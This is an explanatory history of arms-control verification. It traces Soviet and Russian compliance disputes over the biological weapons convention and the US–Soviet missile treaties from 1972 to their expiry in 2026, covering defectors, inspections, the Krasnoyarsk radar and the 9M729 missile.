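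The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter privately at least six times. Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the convention and détente. In 1984 the American government publicly accused the Soviet Union of having an offensive programme. The accusation was correct, but the government was also making claims about "Yellow Rain" and Soviet nuclear tests that many scientists rejected. Other governments that shared those doubts had reason to distrust the accusation as well.

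Accounts differ on how good the intelligence was. Kelly writes that Britain and the United States had an impressive collection of it by the mid-1980s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence was meagre in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. Kelly may have seen more, because he had worked for the British government, while Leitenberg and Zilinskas had to rely on declassified material. But he agrees that the intelligence did not persuade senior politicians to act.

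### Pasechnik and the protest of May 1990

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior scientist to leave the programme. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and spent several months describing the programme to intelligence officers. His account was detailed enough for President Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, to confront the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

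On 15 May 1990 the two governments delivered a formal protest in Moscow and said they wanted to settle the matter quietly. They were negotiating with Gorbachev over Germany and nuclear weapons, and did not want to weaken him against his opponents at home. So the public did not hear about their evidence, which was the best any government had obtained in fifteen years.

That month Lev Zaikov, the party official in charge of defence industry, sent Gorbachev a three-page summary of the programme that included some false statements and a claim that the United States was doing the same. So Gorbachev knew about the programme by then at the latest. He first told Western leaders that he would find out, and later that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, took the draft of an official denial to the foreign ministry. He recalled in his memoirs that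 Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, admitted to knowing that none of it was true.

### The visits of 1991

Under this pressure, Gorbachev invited British and American specialists to visit Biopreparat. The two sides spent months negotiating which sites the visitors could see, how long they could stay and which vaccinations they needed. Biopreparat's institutes used the time to clean up and prepare their stories.

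In January 1991 a team of about 15 people, including interpreters, went to four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories and test chambers, which they said were under quarantine. At Koltsovo a member of the technical staff admitted that the institute was studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted him. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said that equipment the visitors found suspicious was for agriculture or grinding salt.

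Kelly thought these explanations absurd, and the visits convinced both governments that Pasechnik had told the truth. But the team did not find what Kelly calls a "smoking gun". It had too little time, could not study documents and had to argue over taking samples.

The Soviet side then insisted on visiting American sites, and its team went to four in December 1991. Three had belonged to the American programme before 1969. The visitors saw derelict equipment and empty storage bunkers, and claimed that the United States was keeping the capacity to start again. Kelly thought this was an attempt to produce an accusation to match the Western one.

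### Yeltsin's admission and the second defector

The Soviet Union dissolved that month, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, had less reason than Gorbachev to protect its secrets. Under American pressure he acknowledged the programme in early 1992, and on 11 April he banned by decree all work that breached the convention. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the region's Communist Party leader when it happened.

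Yeltsin ordered the programme to end, but he did not control the people who ran it. He complained that officials were obstructing his attempts to learn what was happening. In the summer of 1992, another defector from the Leningrad institute reported that forbidden work was continuing. Ten years later, many of Biopreparat's site directors were still in their posts.

Alibekov moved to the United States in autumn 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He knew much more about Biopreparat as a whole than Pasechnik did, and had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, so he could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. His account was not always reliable. His memoirs describe plans to put biological weapons on SS-18 long-range missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody had completed or tested such a system.

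### The Trilateral process

On 14 September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement, now known as the Trilateral Agreement, to settle the remaining doubts. Russia said it had stopped offensive research and closed its test sites. It agreed to let visitors into any non-military biological site at any time, provided they respected commercial secrets. The three governments also planned working groups on six subjects, including joint work on defences and the conversion of weapons laboratories, but only the visits took place.

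That November, the first Western delegation observed a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. Its members asked all the questions while the Russian investigators listened. The Russians concluded that nothing improper was going on, but the visitors left unconvinced.

British and American teams visited three new sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and returned to Obolensk. They were entitled to visit only four sites, so they argued with Russia about what counted as one site. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations that the visitors suspected were on the same grounds. Russia counted each legal entity as a separate site, and would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. At three of the four sites, the teams still found signs of work that the convention prohibited, such as large production areas in hardened buildings and space for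 weapons-filling lines.

Russian teams made return visits to three American sites in February 1994 and one British site in March. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The British site was Evans Medical in Liverpool, which the Russians suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the 1991 Gulf War, and it satisfied the visitors without much trouble.

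These return visits slowly turned the process away from its purpose, which for Britain and the United States was to investigate a country that had admitted cheating. Once Russia had won equal rights, it could answer every question about its laboratories with one about theirs. By 1994 it was also demanding access to American military laboratories abroad, and detailed rules on the length and aims of each visit, before it would discuss opening its own military sites, which Western inspectors never entered.

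Kelly mainly blames Russia for the collapse, but thinks Britain and the United States should have resisted reciprocity harder. The two governments also had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed. Officials did not meet again after October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the process, but received no answer.

Kelly's account calls for some caution because the reports of the visits are still secret, so outsiders cannot check what he says the teams saw. But the main fact does not depend on him, because Russia itself had admitted the violation. The other parties had detected the largest known breach of an arms treaty, yet even after its admission Russia suffered no serious penalty and never gave a full account of what it had done. Iklé had warned of this outcome in 1961.

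### The inspection protocol of 2001

Other parties to the convention were meanwhile trying to add inspections to it. After government experts studied the technical options, the parties began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty, in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. An international organisation would have visited these sites occasionally and could have investigated suspected violations elsewhere.

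The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, the main US objections were that the protocol would not verify compliance effectively, would let cheats claim that inspectors had cleared them, and would expose the secrets of biotechnology firms and defensive laboratories. At a conference that December, the parties could not agree on whether to continue negotiations, and they suspended the meeting for a year.

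The objections conflicted, because more visits and wider access would have made the protocol better at finding violations but would also have exposed more secrets. The transparency-security trade-off is unusually severe here because inspectors need to understand the same production methods that companies want to keep secret. The Russian visits had made American drug companies strongly opposed to inspection, and Kelly thinks this contributed to the rejection.

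The United States also had defensive secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. American officials considered this lawful because its purpose was defensive. A foreign inspector might well have disagreed, and examining the model could not have settled whether it was lawful.

### Would inspectors have caught the programme?

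Soviet leaders seem to have feared inspection. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed what to do about biological weapons because a treaty on chemical weapons, then under negotiation, might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the lines that filled the weapons. Military and Biopreparat officials obtained repeated delays, but destroyed both between 1989 and 1991. The prospect of inspection under a different treaty therefore helped to remove the most incriminating part of the programme, though advanced research, which was easier to explain, continued.

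The programme's size would also have helped inspectors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Soviet Union had 500 biological laboratories and factories, that 50 of them belonged to the programme, and that inspectors chose five a year at random. Over five years they would make 25 visits, and the chance that at least one was to a guilty site would be

1 − 0.9^25 = 0.93.

Recognising a guilty site would have been much harder. If inspectors saw through the cover story at only one guilty site in ten, the chance of success on each visit would fall to 1 per cent, and over five years to

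1 − 0.99^25 = 0.22.

The real visitors did see through the cover stories, but they had advantages that ordinary inspectors would have lacked. Pasechnik had told them which buildings to look at and what to ask. They also arrived believing that their hosts were lying. Kelly says that intelligence, above all the defectors' information, gave the teams a standard for judging what they saw. Without it, they might have taken a large fermenting tank at a vaccine institute for ordinary vaccine equipment.

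Dual-use laboratories, those with both peaceful and military uses, cannot hide everything. A state that wants an arsenal eventually has to test and fill weapons, which requires equipment that a vaccine factory does not need. The teams noticed such equipment even after their hosts had spent months preparing. Inspectors would have far less to notice in a programme with a few small laboratories and no stockpile.

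Routine inspection in the 1970s would probably have made the Soviet programme smaller and slower, and pushed the most obvious work into military sites. Inspectors would have had good grounds for suspicion sooner, but no proof unless they could enter those military sites too. The Soviet Union refused such access even after a defector had exposed the programme, so it is very unlikely to have agreed to it in 1972.

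Defectors provided the best evidence, but other states cannot count on a defection. The Soviet programme employed thousands of people, yet no senior scientist defected until fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Secrecy rules limited what each person could reveal, and intelligence services kept secret what the defectors told them. Iraq also understated its biological programme until a senior official defected in 1995.

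### Accusations and negotiations in 2026

The doubts about Russia have lasted more than thirty years. By 2012 Russia officially denied that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme, contradicting Yeltsin, and Russian law made it a crime to disclose information about it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that Russia might still have parts of the programme, but that conditions at the three closed military institutes might also be better than people feared. The American government was more definite in its compliance report of April 2022, which found that Russia, China and North Korea were failing to meet their commitments under the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The government has published little of its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the finding about Russia rests on new intelligence and how much on Russia's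 old refusal to open the sites.

In 2026 Britain said that Russia had "highly likely" used a toxin, epibatidine, to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, though one poisoning would not show that Russia has an arsenal. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office made the accusation in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, addressed to the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That ban also covers toxins, and the body has its own inspectors.

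In 2022 Russia made its own accusation, alleging that the United States was funding military biological work in Ukraine, and asked the Security Council to set up a commission under the convention. The Council rejected the request that November (Kommersant, *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*). In June 2026 the Russian defence ministry claimed that newly released American documents, including a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied dangerous germs, supported its case, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). But public health laboratories everywhere study such germs, and their presence does not prove a violation of the convention without evidence of a hostile purpose.

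In October 2026 the United States warned Russia that it was breaching its international health obligations by not disclosing details about a worker from a plague research centre who had died in Siberia, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. The report does not allege weapons work. But as in 1980, foreign governments are asking Moscow to explain a death, and the convention gives them no right to send anyone to investigate.

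The parties began to discuss verification again after a conference in 2022 set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Most delegations support the draft report, but Iran and Russia have objected to it in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August 2026 the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures.

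CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of that session. But no part of it binds anyone until everyone accepts the whole. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse if they fail. If they succeed, the convention will gain a body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation. It will still have no inspectors, because the passages on verification only list subjects for later discussion.

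## Missile treaties from satellites to inspectors to expiry, 1972 to 2026

In May 1972, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, one limiting long-range nuclear missiles and the other limiting defences against them. At first each side monitored the other's missiles only from outside, mainly by satellite. From 1988 it could also send inspectors, but neither side has inspected the other's missiles since 2020. The last of the treaties that followed the 1972 agreements expired in February 2026.

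### Counting launchers from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, had taken two and a half years. The agreement on missiles froze the number of launchers, which are the silos (underground shafts) and submarine tubes that fire missiles. It was meant to last five years, until the parties could replace it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep the 1,054 silos it had, and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) also allowed the United States up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950. They had 656 and 740 at the time, including those under construction, and had to retire an older launcher for each tube they added.

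The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. Satellites could not see a missile stored in a warehouse or the warheads under its nose cone. But a silo took many months to dig and line with concrete, and only a few shipyards could build missile submarines. The Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors at its missile bases. A State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

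The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, but the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not count. The United States was also well ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

### Several warheads on one missile

These warheads were multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The missile's main engines lift a small final stage that carries the warheads. This stage turns and adjusts its speed before releasing each warhead, so a single missile can hit several targets many kilometres apart.

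The United States began deploying these missiles in 1970, when it was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* gives this lead as the reason the agreements did not restrict the missiles. The negotiators had discussed a ban, but neither government seems to have tried very hard to get one. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban with on-site inspection, which Moscow was bound to reject. The Soviets proposed to ban production but not testing, which would have let them catch up and which the Americans could not have verified.

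By the late 1970s the American missile force looked roughly like this:

| Missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Titan II | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Poseidon (submarines) | 496 | about 10 | 4,960 |
| Polaris (submarines) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | | about 7,270 |

The United States had the same 1,710 launchers as in 1972. A Polaris missile could carry three warheads, but analysts counted them as one because they all fell on one target. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. By the Pentagon's count, which includes bomber weapons, the American total rose from about 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,200 at the start of 1979, and the Soviet total from about 2,500 to 5,000. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* gives a larger combined increase of 12,000 warheads over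 the decade, perhaps because it counts more kinds of weapon.

This was circumvention on a far larger scale than the navies' rush to build cruisers after 1922, and both governments had expected it. Putting several warheads on each missile also made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy 500 enemy missiles, but with ten per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos using only 200 missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the negotiation, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

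President Carter and Brezhnev signed the next agreement, SALT II, in June 1979. It had a better counting rule. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Other countries could observe the tests by radar, so they did not have to inspect the missiles themselves.

### What each side agreed not to hide

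Article V of the Interim Agreement protected each side's national technical means of verification from interference and banned "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. But neither country had to change its existing construction or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The American delegation complained in advance about covers over submarines.

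A new body, the Standing Consultative Commission, let the two sides discuss complaints privately and avoid public quarrels. One early case concerned new Soviet silos of an unusual design, which Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists among alleged Soviet violations. Moscow said they were launch control centres, and the American government eventually accepted this. The Soviet side complained about the large shelters that the Americans put over Minuteman silos during construction, and the United States made the shelters smaller and later stopped using them. Both complaints arose from what satellites had revealed.

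The commission could not settle disputes over things that the agreement had left vague. The parties promised not to increase the size of a silo "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent. But if a builder adds 15 per cent to both the width and the depth, the volume grows by

1.15³ − 1 = 0.52,

or about half. SALT II later set a limit of 32 per cent on the increase in volume.

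The negotiators also banned converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but they did not agree on what a heavy missile was. The Soviet side refused to accept a definition, so the Americans announced that they would treat any missile much bigger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was considerably bigger than the missile it replaced and carried six warheads. Critics in Washington called this cheating, but the American announcement did not bind the Soviet Union.

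A longer dispute concerned telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. American listening stations picked up the Soviet signals. Analysts could use a missile's acceleration to estimate the weight it carried, and small changes in the speed of its final stage to estimate how many warheads it could release. The Soviet Union began to encrypt some of this data in the 1970s. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, but did not specify which measurements verification required.

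In 1984 the Reagan administration declared that Soviet encryption violated SALT II's limits on encrypting missile test data. Soviet officials asked which data the Americans were missing. The Americans refused to say, because the answer would have revealed what their listening stations could intercept. SALT II was also not legally in force, because the Senate had not approved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments had said they would observe it anyway, but Reagan abandoned it in 1986. The dispute ended only with START I in 1991, which banned almost all encryption of missile test data and required each side to give the other its recordings.

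### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The second agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. If one side could shoot down most of an attack, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended areas, later cut to one, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each.

The negotiators worried that a country might prepare a nationwide defence and then break out of the treaty. It could build interceptors fairly quickly, but the huge radars needed to guide them took years, so the treaty also restricted radars. Article VI(b), quoted in a memorandum published by the U.S. State Department, allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of a country's territory and "oriented outward". Such a radar can warn of an attack, but it is badly placed to guide interceptors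 defending the interior and is easy for an enemy to destroy. The rule was easy to check because a satellite photograph shows where a radar stands and which way it faces.

In the summer of 1983, American analysts used satellite photographs to find a large radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. A 1985 press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, describes a complex 479 feet long and 288 feet wide. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across Siberia. In early 1984 the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification.

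Soviet officials said the radar would track satellites, which the treaty did not restrict. A radar's purpose was the only part of the rule that nobody could check from a photograph. But the building was nearly identical to a radar at Pechora, in the north of European Russia, which the Soviet Union acknowledged was for early warning. Even prominent American supporters of arms control, such as Robert McNamara and George Kennan, publicly called the new radar a violation, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

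The American government was less frank about the radar's purpose. Some officials and outside experts suggested that it was part of a secret nationwide defence. But a CIA report of June 1986, which the agency kept secret until 2000, concluded that the radar would close the last gap in the Soviet early-warning system. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) adds that the CIA also knew the radar was in the wrong place because the site was close to transport and saved money. The radar did breach the treaty, but it gave the Soviet Union little military advantage.

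Soviet officials admitted the breach privately long before they did so publicly. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal memo that the radar contradicted the treaty. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had helped American scientists set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, took members of the US Congress to see the radar. They left with more than 1,000 photographs.

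The next month Gorbachev offered to halt construction of the radar for a year, and George Shultz, the American secretary of state, replied that the Soviet Union had to dismantle it. Soviet ministers then discussed what they might get in exchange for giving it up. In August 1988 Viktor Karpov, who would later help to deny the germ weapons programme, privately conceded to an American official that the radar was "in the wrong location", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. He offered to remove all of the radar's capabilities except tracking objects in space.

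The United States refused. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, Washington announced at the end of that month that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood. It added that it might declare a "material breach", which would give it legal grounds to end the treaty. Moscow tried handing the radar to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the argument had become about losing face.

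The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave in on the radar at a meeting with his American counterpart in September 1989. A month later, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported, he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation. He said the leaders had needed time to learn the truth, although he had signed one of the ministers' papers on the radar two years earlier. Workers began demolishing it in 1990.

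Michael Ruhle, a NATO official, uses the case to argue that steady pressure works on a violator. Two American presidents did refuse every half-measure. But the Soviet Union could not hide a building of that size or claim that it faced another way, and Gorbachev badly wanted a treaty on long-range missiles, which mattered much more to him than the radar. The Soviet government even hoped to gain from its confession. Shevardnadze said that it gave Moscow the moral right to press its complaint about the radars that the United States was modernising in Greenland and England. The complaint had some merit, since neither place is on the edge of American territory, but the United States kept both radars.

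### Inspectors at the factory gate

While the two governments argued about the radar, they agreed to the strictest inspections either had yet accepted. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. SALT II had counted land-based missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres as intercontinental, so the two treaties left no gap between them.

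By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, by burning, blowing up, crushing or launching them. Each country kept the nuclear warheads and guidance systems and could use them again. Inspectors checked the rest in five ways:

| Inspection | What inspectors checked | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Whether each declared site held the declared number of missiles | Summer 1988 |
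| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and launchers | 1988–91 |
| Close-out | That a site had stopped all banned activity | As each site closed |
| Short-notice | That banned missiles had not returned | 1988–2001, at first 20 a year and finally 10 |
| Permanent | What left one missile factory in each country | 1988–2001 |

The permanent watch in the Soviet Union was at Votkinsk, a town about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. Its factory had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the long-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, and an SS-20 could have left the factory in an SS-25's container. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived beside the factory and checked every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. They could have up to eight containers opened each year, and later they X-rayed missiles as they left. Soviet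 inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket factory in Utah.

The factory watch shows how inspectors can deal with a permitted weapon that resembles a forbidden one. Missiles had to pass through the gate before they could be used, so inspectors could check them there without searching the factory or learning how it made them. In March 1990, however, the Soviet side sent missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them, while the two governments argued over how much the images would reveal.

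The inspectors could visit only declared sites. The United States had at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. When Soviet negotiators signaled that they might agree, American officials thought about having Soviet inspectors in American laboratories and weapons factories, and dropped the demand.

START I, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, used these methods for long-range weapons and added the inspection of warheads. Each party declared how many warheads each type of missile carried. Inspectors could pick a missile and look at its front end, under a cover that hid the design of the warheads but not their number. SALT I, signed nineteen years earlier, had not counted warheads. Under START I, a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it held, so the real forces could exceed the nominal ceiling of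 6,000.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. The ban had no end date, but from then on each side had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence to check compliance.

American intelligence agencies think that by the mid-2000s Russia was probably developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. A cruise missile flies on wings, like a small pilotless aircraft, and its range is hard to judge from tests. For ballistic missiles, the treaty counted the longest distance flown in any test, because no army would trust such a missile to fly much further in war. But a former American negotiator explained in Just Security that engineers can rely on a cruise missile after testing it at half its full range. The treaty therefore defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out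 of fuel, which the negotiators knew the other side would struggle to measure.

The treaty allowed a country to test long-range cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land if they were meant for ships or aircraft. According to ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia abused this exception in two steps. It first flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, as if the missile were meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that it knew could fly further than the treaty allowed. The missile's manufacturer, Novator, was also developing similar missiles that were legal, which made the tests harder to tell apart.

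Years passed between the first American suspicions and the end of the treaty.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2000s | Russia begins test flights |
| End of 2011 | American officials see a possible violation |
| 2013 | Washington raises it with Moscow |
| July 2014 | Washington publicly accuses Russia |
| 2015 | Russia has completed its test programme |
| November 2016 | The treaty's commission discusses the dispute and makes no progress |
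| November 2017 | An American official publicly names the missile |
| Late 2018 | Russia has deployed several battalions, according to American intelligence |
| 2 August 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty |

Russia denied everything and kept asking for details. This put the Americans in the same position as in the telemetry dispute, because more detail would have shown Russia how they had caught it. Christopher Ford of the National Security Council named the missile, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said that its range was legal. In November 2018 a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn about Russian technology, according to The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018).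 In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign attachés a launcher and a missile container and gave the range as 480 kilometres, which the attachés could not check because they could not measure the missile's fuel tank from outside the container.

Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. Its strongest charge concerned missile defence launchers in Romania, which were of a type that ships use to fire long-range cruise missiles. The United States said that the Romanian launchers could not fire such missiles. But sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a cruise missile from the same type of launcher on an island off California. The test made Russia's concern more plausible, though it did not prove that the launchers in Romania were illegal.

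The American evidence remains secret, so outsiders cannot check the account of the tests. However, the missile's use in war seems to have shown its range. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine many times since August, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

Inspectors probably would not have found the missile, although people often link the violation to the end of inspections. They had been entitled to visit only declared sites, and their permanent post was at a factory for ballistic missiles, not at Novator. Intelligence detected the tests within a few years at the latest. The failure came afterwards, when the United States responded for five years mostly by holding meetings. It then left the treaty and began to test similar missiles, which in Iklé's terms only restored the balance. Russia kept its missiles and lost a treaty it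 may not have wanted anyway. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that Russia's neighbours could build weapons that Russia could not. President Trump had his own reason to leave, since China had never joined the treaty and had many missiles in the banned range.

### New START

From 2019, New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear missiles. Presidents Obama and Medvedev had signed it in April 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it capped each country's launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the last limit guarded against breakout, because a country with hundreds of empty launchers could fill them quickly.

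Each side had to declare the actual number of warheads on each missile. Inspectors could make 18 visits a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes, and on ten of these they could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. Ten missiles a year seems few. But if a country had secretly added warheads to a tenth of its missiles, the chance of finding at least one of these in a year was

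1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65,

and one wrong number was enough to prove a false declaration.

The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. They extended the treaty by five years in early 2021. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, and in February 2023 Putin "suspended" Russia's participation. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that talks include the British and French arsenals. The following month, Ryabkov said that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). In response, the United States stopped supplying its own data.

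Russia was open about this breach. It announced that it had stopped doing what it had promised, but said it would still respect the numerical limits. It appears to have largely done so. Working without inspectors, the State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits, though it reported that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. A small excess would have made no military difference, but American planners could no longer be as sure of the number of warheads as they had been when inspectors could check on site.

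In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a new and better one. His officials complained that New START had not covered Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or some of its newer long-range ones, and that China, whose arsenal was growing, had no limits.

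The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) declared that neither side had any remaining obligations. Six days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. RFE/RL's *New START* reported that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, denied that the two governments had any informal agreement.

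Either country could exceed the limits without building a single missile, because many of its missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many weapons each could add:

| Weapons | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

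If the United States and Russia loaded all the warheads they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, but submarines would have to return to port in turn, which would take many months. The missiles have room for more warheads because SALT I did not limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. To meet the limits of START I and New START, both countries removed warheads from some of these missiles but left them able to carry the full number.

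The US air force said it was ready to put extra warheads on its land-based missiles if the president ordered it, according to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the navy had begun to put more missiles on some submarines, and that the State Department had suggested resuming nuclear tests. The submarine claim calls for caution because the Federation of American Scientists expected reopening the disused missile tubes to take at least several months.

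On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. They promised to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but agreed on no limits. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China says the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, since each has more than 5,000 warheads and China has about 600. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported in December that no negotiations were under way with either country.

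### Cheating, withdrawal and expiry

The missile agreements ended in different ways, and secret cheating helped to end only one of them.

| Agreement | Period | Main compliance problem | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–77 | Disputes over vague terms | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Krasnoyarsk radar, later demolished | United States withdrew |
| SALT II | 1979–86, never legally in force | Encrypted telemetry | United States stopped observing it |
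| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 9M729 missile | United States withdrew |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Minor disputes over inspection | Expired |
| New START | 2011–26 | Russia refused inspections and data | Expired |

The ABM Treaty lasted more than a decade after its most serious breach. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, without accusing Russia of cheating. He wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, and the treaty forbade any nationwide defence, however small.

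The withdrawal was lawful because either party could leave if it itself judged that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Interim Agreement had the same clause, and in 1972 the American delegation said that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries failed to agree on fuller limits on missiles within five years. Neither country would have been likely to sign without such a clause, but it meant that the treaty could last only as long as both wanted it.

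Open withdrawal at least let the other side prepare. Russia knew in December 2001 that the ABM Treaty's limits would end in June 2002, while the United States spent years working out what Russia's 9M729 missile was. A secret violation also leaves only the honest party restrained, which American intelligence believed was Russia's aim. Such violations can do lasting damage to later negotiations. In 2023, members of a congressional committee argued against New START on the grounds that Russia could not be trusted.

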